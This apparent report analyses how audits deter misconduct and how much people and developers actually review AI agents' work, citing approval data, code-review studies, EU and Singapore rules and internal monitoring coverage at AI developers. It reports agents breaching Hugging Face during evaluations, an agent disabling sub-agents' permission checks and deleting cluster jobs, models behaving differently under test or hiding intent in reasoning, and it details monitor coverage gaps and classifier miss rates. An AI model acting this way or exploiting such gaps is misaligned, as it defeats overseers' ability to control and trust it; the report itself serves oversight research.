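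A mayor who knew the odds would have no reason to react to a past audit, because the lottery is just as likely to pick the town again. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors didn't know how likely future audits were and revised their guesses after being audited. Audits of neighbouring towns also reduced corruption, by about 7.5% for each additional audited neighbour, in towns with local media, where the mayor was likely to hear about them.

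The audits did not reduce mismanagement, which the researchers measured separately from corruption. Deterrence works on deliberate choices such as stealing, and a mayor can't correct a lack of management skill as easily.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the chance of an audit was closer to that of a spot check. Brazil's audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, politicians could anticipate the timetable of audits, and the effects were less lasting. Reports released just before an election reduced corruption in the short term, but the improvement faded in later rounds.

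### What made the audits work

The people under inspection had good reason to believe that audits would take place. In Indonesia, the agency sent each village a letter and audited one village in every participating subdistrict during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real. Brazil held its audit lotteries in public, alongside the national lottery.

The auditors also had reasons to report what they found. In Gujarat, factories under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors didn't take all the measurements. Under the reform, auditors received 45,000 per audit. Brazil recruits its auditors by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them out in teams. Its central office picks the projects they inspect, so an auditor can't agree to inspect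 different ones.

In Gujarat the auditors were checked too, through repeat measurements that made false reports risky. Their reports became much more accurate when the bonus for accuracy began. But Duflo and colleagues introduced most of their changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Olken has a similar concern about villages that get to know their auditors, and suggests rotating auditors.

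Finally, bad audit results had consequences. In Indonesia, village heads who faced re-election within two years responded most strongly, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in their audited villages. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. This probably explains why the worst polluters improved most. In Brazil, a past audit raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences, though this figure depends on their model of how mayors behave.

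An invoice company could meet these conditions quite cheaply. It could tell suppliers about the checks, let software pick which invoices to check, have a second clerk recheck 20 of the 100 each day, and end contracts over proven fraud. The clerk should not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the agent's success.

### Patrols and alarms

An organisation can also wait for the people affected to complain. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, then investigates their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, and that observers had mistaken this preference for neglect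 of oversight.

Complaints can reveal rare faults that a sample would almost certainly miss. A supplier that the agent fails to pay has only its own account to check and will probably call within weeks. The supplier may also know facts that aren't in the log, for example that it never changed its bank.

Olken's experiment also tested something like an alarm by distributing hundreds of invitations in some villages to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but had no clear effect on missing materials.

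Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions matched inflated spending on materials better than missing wages. Workers had a personal reason to object to stolen wages, but the loss from a thinner layer of gravel fell on the whole village, so each person could leave the complaining to others.

Who handles complaints also matters. Olken's team gave some villagers anonymous comment forms as well as invitations. When schools distributed the forms, missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points, though the drop was not statistically significant in every analysis. When neighbourhood heads connected with the village government distributed them, missing spending did not fall, and the comments were more favourable. An invoice company would make a similar mistake if it let its invoice agent handle suppliers' complaints about the agent's own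 payments.

Alarms fail when the people affected don't notice the fault or have no reason to report it. A supplier whose bank details an agent has copied to an outside server may never find out. A customer overcharged by 10p probably won't check, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by an agent has no way to compare her file with the others. A supplier paid twice may notice but keep quiet. Patrols are most valuable for faults like these, so an operator could rely on complaints to find missed payments and save the clerk's time for checking duplicate payments and data access.

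### What carries over to software agents

Deterrence still works on the people and companies around an agent. A supplier who pads invoices has the same reason to fear an audit whether a clerk or an agent reads them. An operator that could lose its customers or pay a fine has a reason to supervise its agents, and a vendor that could lose sales has a reason to fix them. The results from Gujarat give reason to distrust an audit that a vendor has arranged and paid for.

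The agent itself has no contract to lose. Telling it that a clerk will check 1% of its work might change what it does, as any instruction might, but the agent faces no penalty if the clerk finds a fault. Finding a fault changes the agent only if someone then retrains it or changes its instructions, tools or permissions. If the clerk corrects one invoice and tells nobody, the agent can make the same mistake the next day.

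Spot checks on agents therefore lose a benefit that they have with people. In Indonesia, officials stole less even before the final auditors arrived, but a check on an agent improves its work only after the check finds a fault and someone acts on it. This makes the low odds of finding rare faults in a small sample matter more. However, a correction can reach every run at once. A rule that stops the agent from paying a changed account until staff have phoned the supplier protects all 10,000 invoices a day, whereas auditors have to persuade officials one village at a time. The operator should send findings to someone with the authority to make such changes, and hold that person responsible if the same fault returns.

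A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour during an obvious inspection is weak evidence about its ordinary work.

Indonesian officials may have hired relatives because the auditors weren't looking at jobs. An agent could develop a similar gap without intending to. If engineers correct only the faults on the clerk's checklist, the agent may make fewer of those while other faults continue or become more common. The clerk can reduce this risk by fully reviewing some invoices against the bank's records and the supplier's own account, without a checklist.

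## How scrutiny of deployed agents changes with experience

A check improves an agent's work only if somebody finds the fault, so an operator needs to know whether its people keep looking for faults as they get used to the agent. In short laboratory experiments, complacency appeared within about 20 minutes. Records from real use, which cover months, show that people change how they supervise agents, but they don't show whether people miss more faults as a result.

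### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents in Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The company could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the API it could examine only individual tool calls, and it took a random sample of 998,481. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they used Anthropic's model Claude to classify it.

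Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured this by turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

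Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. This fall is consistent with the rise in interruptions among the public, because the staff figure tracks change over time as the product improved, while the public figure compares users with different amounts of experience.

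On the API, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that involvement may fall because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

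The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an invoice agent that confidently accepts a fraudster's bank details would not stop to ask.

### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

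The other possibility is that users stop checking what the agent does. More frequent interruptions are evidence against this, since users can't interrupt to correct a mistake they haven't seen. But some increase would happen anyway, because a user who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing the prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Suppose a new user refuses seven prompts and interrupts five times over 100 turns. If he later switches to automatic approval and interrupts nine times over the same number of turns, his interruption rate has nearly doubled, but he stops the agent nine times instead of 12.

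Many interruptions have little to do with catching faults. In a sample of 500,000, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. A user can stop a slow agent without having read any of its work. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

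To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many mistakes each user missed, early on and later. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in a new user's first 1,000 turns, and he catches 15. A year later the agent has improved and makes eight in the same number of turns. If he catches six, he is as alert as before and simply has less to correct. If he catches two, he has largely stopped looking, and he now misses six mistakes instead of five, even though the agent makes fewer. In both cases his interventions fall and the agent's success rate rises, as happened among Anthropic's staff.

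Researchers could measure missed faults by independently reviewing a random sample of each user's past sessions, or by planting harmless test faults, as airports do when they insert fake threats into X-ray images. Nobody appears to have published either kind of data for users of a deployed agent. A later Anthropic report on agentic coding covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to show how individuals change.

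### Users who stay and users who leave

The rise in automatic approval could also happen without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but 50 of the other 80 stop using it, automatic approvers make up 40% of the remaining users. People who dislike handing over control may be the most likely to leave.

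The most experienced people in Anthropic's data are unusually heavy users. The chart of automatic approval, published on 18 February 2026, covers only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Their habits may be a poor guide to those of an accounts clerk who uses an agent twice a week.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. The product starts with manual approval, so some users may be adjusting it to a preference they always had. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more human input, which would increase interruptions. Comparing the same people over time on similar tasks would address most of these problems.

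### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

Anthropic's post on auto mode reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. That rate doesn't measure how much people's attention to what they approve declines, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, and the post gives no other measurement of it.

Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful actions. A careful user refuses all ten, and also refuses 60 harmless ones because she would rather do the job another way. A careless user refuses 70 at random without reading any. Both accept 93% of the prompts, but the careful user approves none of the harmful actions, while the careless user approves about nine.

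Approval times and responses to planted harmful requests would be better measures of scrutiny than the overall acceptance rate. Users who approve long commands in under a second can't have read them. If they refuse fewer planted harmful requests in their sixth month than in their first, they have become less careful, even though their overall acceptance rate might barely change because so few requests are harmful.

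Before auto mode, users who were tired of prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, or turn off all the prompts. Auto mode replaces most prompts with the two-stage classifier described earlier. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

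When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way to continue. The user is involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Real problems should be more common among the cases that reach the user than among routine prompts, and so easier to notice.

The classifier is better than a user reading each prompt only if she would refuse fewer than about 83% of such overeager actions. Nobody has published the rate at which real users refuse them. The classifier's own rate may also be too high, because Anthropic took its 52 test cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore contains no overeager actions that everyone missed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, it would miss more than 17% in practice.

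### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checked what. A developer or agent submits changes as a pull request, which other people can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

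The table shows how review changed. The last two columns convert the shares into counts per 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the earlier shares apply to that period.

| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| No review by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
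| A person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | 155 |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work mainly by approving about twice as many without comment.

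Lack of time explains this at least as well as growing trust in agents. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and found that those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have checked AI's work less carefully than other work. Some of the change was also a management decision, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through automated review and approval.

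The study found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but neither measure would reveal an undiscovered security hole or code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate also stayed roughly level, but that is weak evidence of quality when the checks before merging have become easier to pass.

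How much the company lost depends on what automated reviewers can catch. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed and that developers closed without merging. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the automated feedback was useful enough to act on. Merged pull requests might have received better feedback, so this sample probably understates how useful the tools are.

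### Whether reviewers of public code look less closely

Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, have consistently found that agents' work often gets little visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests received some review, but other agents did all the reviewing in 58% of those cases. Only about 30% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

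*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents and found no visible feedback or changes by a reviewer in 79% of them. The share with visible human involvement ranged from one of 167 for OpenAI's Codex to 29 of 49 for Copilot. Some developers may have corrected the agent before it submitted anything.

Independent review is also rarer for agents' work. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted the change also merged it in 78% of merged pull requests by agents, compared with 58% of those by people. A developer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment, but an operator that later has to show who checked the change will have no record of that review.

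These snapshots don't show whether review is getting weaker. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' code became more common across 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, over 50% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human work, which stayed at about 14%.

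*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers instead, which avoids much of the problem of different people joining and leaving. It examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to the latest. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. Approval of human work fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers were approving agents' work by reflex as their workload grew.

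*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds that approval rises with a reviewer's experience of agents, after allowing for the date and the size of the change. About 65% of reviewers showed this increase.

Both trends can occur together, since a project can start requiring human review of every change while its reviewers put less effort into each one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that even the direction of some results depends on definitions, such as whether the developer who started an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its work. Findings also differ on whether AI-generated code gets lighter review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

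*Habituation at the Gate* provides the closest evidence that individual reviewers look less closely with experience. But a reviewer may also learn which tasks an agent does well and give it clearer instructions, in which case its later work would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but a change of the same size can still be easier or better written. Yu and colleagues didn't count the faults that reviewers approved, so their data can't separate justified trust from carelessness.

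### Drivers over four weeks

Researchers who study drivers can observe what people do with their eyes and hands while a machine does the work, which approval records don't show. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent a Volvo to each of ten volunteers and filmed them. The car's Pilot Assist system controls its speed, following distance and lane position, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. The longer the volunteers used the system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

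Published accounts differ on what the most quoted figure from this trial measures. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) first reported that drivers became 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. It changed this to 17 times after finding errors in how analysts had coded the video. The correction describes the 17 as an increase since the start of the trial, but a later analysis that includes the same drivers gives it as the comparison with manual driving and puts the increase since the first two weeks at a little under tenfold.

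That analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups of drivers. The table gives the share of motorway-style driving time they spent on activities such as using a phone, adjusting controls or eating.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
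| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were careful at first and then relaxed, as the theory of complacency predicts. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, its members did more motorway driving, and Volvo had updated the software twice, so the study can't show which of these mattered. If an operator introduces an agent mainly by praising it, the people checking the agent may not be careful even in the first few weeks.

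The later results for groups A and B each rest on a total of an hour or less of driving. Drivers in all three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the trial. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some cautious drivers tried it, disliked it and stopped, so drivers who trusted it would account for a larger share of the remaining hours. Similar selection could affect Anthropic's figures.

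Distraction also doesn't always make drivers miss hazards, and a driver who eats on an empty road may still notice a car braking ahead. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues that tested this link more directly. Drivers using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover when the system unexpectedly failed, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for such failures.

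## What rules, surveys and operators say is recorded and reviewed

The law could require operators to do a minimum amount of checking even as their staff come to trust an agent. So far, most rules for AI set a minimum for what operators record and how long they keep the records, but let operators decide how much of the records anyone reads.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. The operator of an agent is usually the deployer.

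| Article | Who it binds | What it requires | Duty to read the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | No |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand, monitor and stop the system during use | No |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 26 | Deployer | It keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, assigns competent people to oversee the system, and monitors it as the provider's instructions describe | Only if the instructions call for it |

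Article 12 describes what the log is for but mostly doesn't specify its contents. The recorded events must help reveal risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention tool calls, approvals or reasoning traces, so a provider of agents has to work out which of these it must log to serve the law's purposes.

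Under Article 26, the amount of review depends largely on the provider's instructions. A deployer must review 1% of decisions every week if the instructions require it, but if they require only performance monitoring, a glance at a dashboard might be enough. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but this duty concerns the product in general, not one customer's log.

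Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The research on complacency suggests that awareness alone is weak protection.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

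Even after 2027, these articles probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't a listed high-risk use. Accounting and tax law would still require the company to keep its invoices and payment records, but not the transcript that could show why the agent changed a bank account.

Under a separate part of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty starts only once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents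 did.

### Rules that make someone look

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in which software decides when to buy and sell, go further. Since 2018, trading firms have had to keep records and have both the trader in charge and a separate risk team monitor all algorithmic trading in real time. A firm's system must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once, and must compare its own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. Every year, its risk staff must write a report on whether its systems and controls work, and senior managers must approve the report.

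The invoice company could copy much of this. It could send alerts about changed bank details to the accounts team and to someone outside it, and compare the agent's log with the bank's list of payments every day. But trading is easier to supervise this way, because software can instantly compare an order with a limit of, say, €1 million, whereas judging whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions often takes longer. The trading rules also don't set a minimum detection rate, so a firm can comply and still miss many faults.

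Illinois law will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety policies than to catching agents' mistakes. If each audit had a 50% chance of catching a continuing fault, the fault would last a year and a half on average, by the earlier formula for periodic review.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California to amend SB 53, its law on the safety of the most advanced models, to require developers to monitor for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had already announced such monitoring for its own most capable models, so the change would make its competitors do the same.

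### What the Singapore guidance adds

Guidance for agents is more specific about what to record. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The principle on auditability divides the work as follows:

- **Developers** should build logs that capture the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, its outputs and their outcomes, and its reasoning. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
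- **Deployers** should adapt the logging to the agent's work, protect the logs from tampering, and connect them to alerts so that staff can respond to incidents.
- **Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents** should keep their records consistent with one another.

The reasoning record should include plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This will be hard because models often leave what influenced them out of their reasoning.

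Bengio and colleagues say regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This seems to overstate what the EU requires, because Article 12 requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tampering. China's computer emergency response centre comes closer to requiring review, since it calls for a complete mechanism for auditing the logs of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The Singapore principle includes monitoring and alerts but sets no sampling rate.

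The companion report also describes a proposal from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for systems that automatically lose some of their autonomy when they detect a security event. This works like the inspection standard's rule that a single failed batch ends reduced inspection.

Singapore's government published a framework for agents in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can do and define the points at which a person must approve its actions.

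### What surveys can and can't measure

No independent survey seems to give a reliable figure for how much agent activity people review. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. Some of those products may have good monitoring that their developers haven't publicly described.

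*Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) combined a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies. It found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A team can evaluate an agent by hand before release and rarely look at it afterwards, so the 74% doesn't measure the share of runs that people read. Intervening every ten steps would be impractical for agents that work alone for hours.

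One survey suggests that recording what agents do is more common than testing them. LangChain, which sells software for monitoring and testing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 89% had some way to observe what their agents did, but about 52% tested them on prepared cases. LangChain benefits if companies think they need such tools, and its respondents probably include many of its own users. The survey doesn't show how often anyone opened the records.

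### How much Anthropic's monitors read

The most detailed figures come from AI developers describing their own agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports how much of Anthropic's internal traffic monitors review after the fact.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
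| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Where coverage is complete, the monitor doesn't receive the prompt, so it could detect that an agent had deleted files but might not be able to determine whether the user had asked for this. Overall, the monitor that receives both prompt and output covers roughly half of the text from common agent software.

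The 0.2% rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the company samples. If it samples whole runs, the chance of including at least one of six bad runs is about 1.2%. If it samples single requests, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one request from a run of 1,000. But the monitor would see only a few isolated requests from a run of many hours, and might not recognise what the agent was doing.

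Coverage also depends on whether people can get around the monitoring. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. In another case, an employee's use of AI was neither logged nor automatically monitored. An agent working for that employee started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this.

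Anthropic knew that its coverage was incomplete, and in a risk document from no later than April 2026 it listed better coverage of internal monitoring among its hopes. After the summer's incidents, it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those in environments run by other companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and argued that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

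### What Anthropic changed in August

Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. Outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now monitor them continuously, using a monitor set up with information on which systems the model is allowed to access.

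Anthropic then tested its protections on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It reports that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that auto mode would have blocked two. Three incidents are too few to establish a detection rate.

Better detection helps only if people act on the flags. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The invoice company could guard against the same mistake by having a second clerk recheck a random sample of the alerts the first dismissed.

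Anthropic no longer routinely checks a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. According to the October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, the company stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching. A recent repeat on another sample also found nothing.

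This is a reasonable way to reduce checking, since the other reviews continue and the company has gone back to look. But the update doesn't give the size of the samples or the results of any test with planted faults. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the data were clean or the check was poor at finding problems.

### What OpenAI promised after July

OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that before the incident the company monitored many of its main training runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not monitor the cybersecurity evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring where it thought the risk was highest, which is usually sensible, but chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model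 could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

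The monitoring is mandatory when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergo reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations that involve tools. It is also mandatory whenever the more capable Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing is monitored. If it monitored half, the total would rise by about 10%.

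OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, but the agent may have acted well before then. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to investigate, the agent could work for another hour before anyone has to pause it. OpenAI responded faster than this when a model in training reached the internet in September.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a way to terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page, so in August an unanswered page might not have stopped a run. The Next Web reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert, which makes the process sound more automatic than it was.

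The table separates what the two companies report doing from what they intend to do.

| Claim | Status | Figures not given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored a "significant majority" of internal coding agent use before July | Self-reported | The exact share, and how many faults the monitors missed |
| OpenAI notifies staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern | Goal | How often it meets the goal, and the delay before the system surfaces a concern |
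| OpenAI staff pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | Expectation | How often they do so, and how many alerts are false |
| Anthropic blocks attempts to escape its test environments | Self-reported | Rates of missed attempts and wrongful blocks |
| Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and has AI analyse them | Target for 1 January 2027 | The share of the work covered so far |

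OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI also says it used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, the result shows how well it recognises an incident its designers had already studied, but not how well it would detect a new kind of misconduct. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have had to clear that day.

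OpenAI's summary of an earlier test also gives no detection rate. In July 2026, the company replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during long internal sessions, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.

Much of OpenAI's system also depends on reasoning traces, despite their known gaps. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in these traces. Such precautions can fail. Anthropic tries hard to avoid rewarding or penalising models based on their reasoning, because this could teach them to conceal what they are doing, but it discovered that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident.

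### The privacy cost of keeping and reading everything

A complete log contains everything the agent saw. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day, six months of transcripts would hold the bank details, names and correspondence from about 1.8 million invoices in one place. Google's guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, treats logs as a target for attackers and recommends securing them separately from the agent.

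Customers may also object to a supplier keeping their data. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had let them avoid any retention. The company argues that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. It has caught several cases of someone using a stolen account or access key against the customer it belonged to, only because it could compare many requests.

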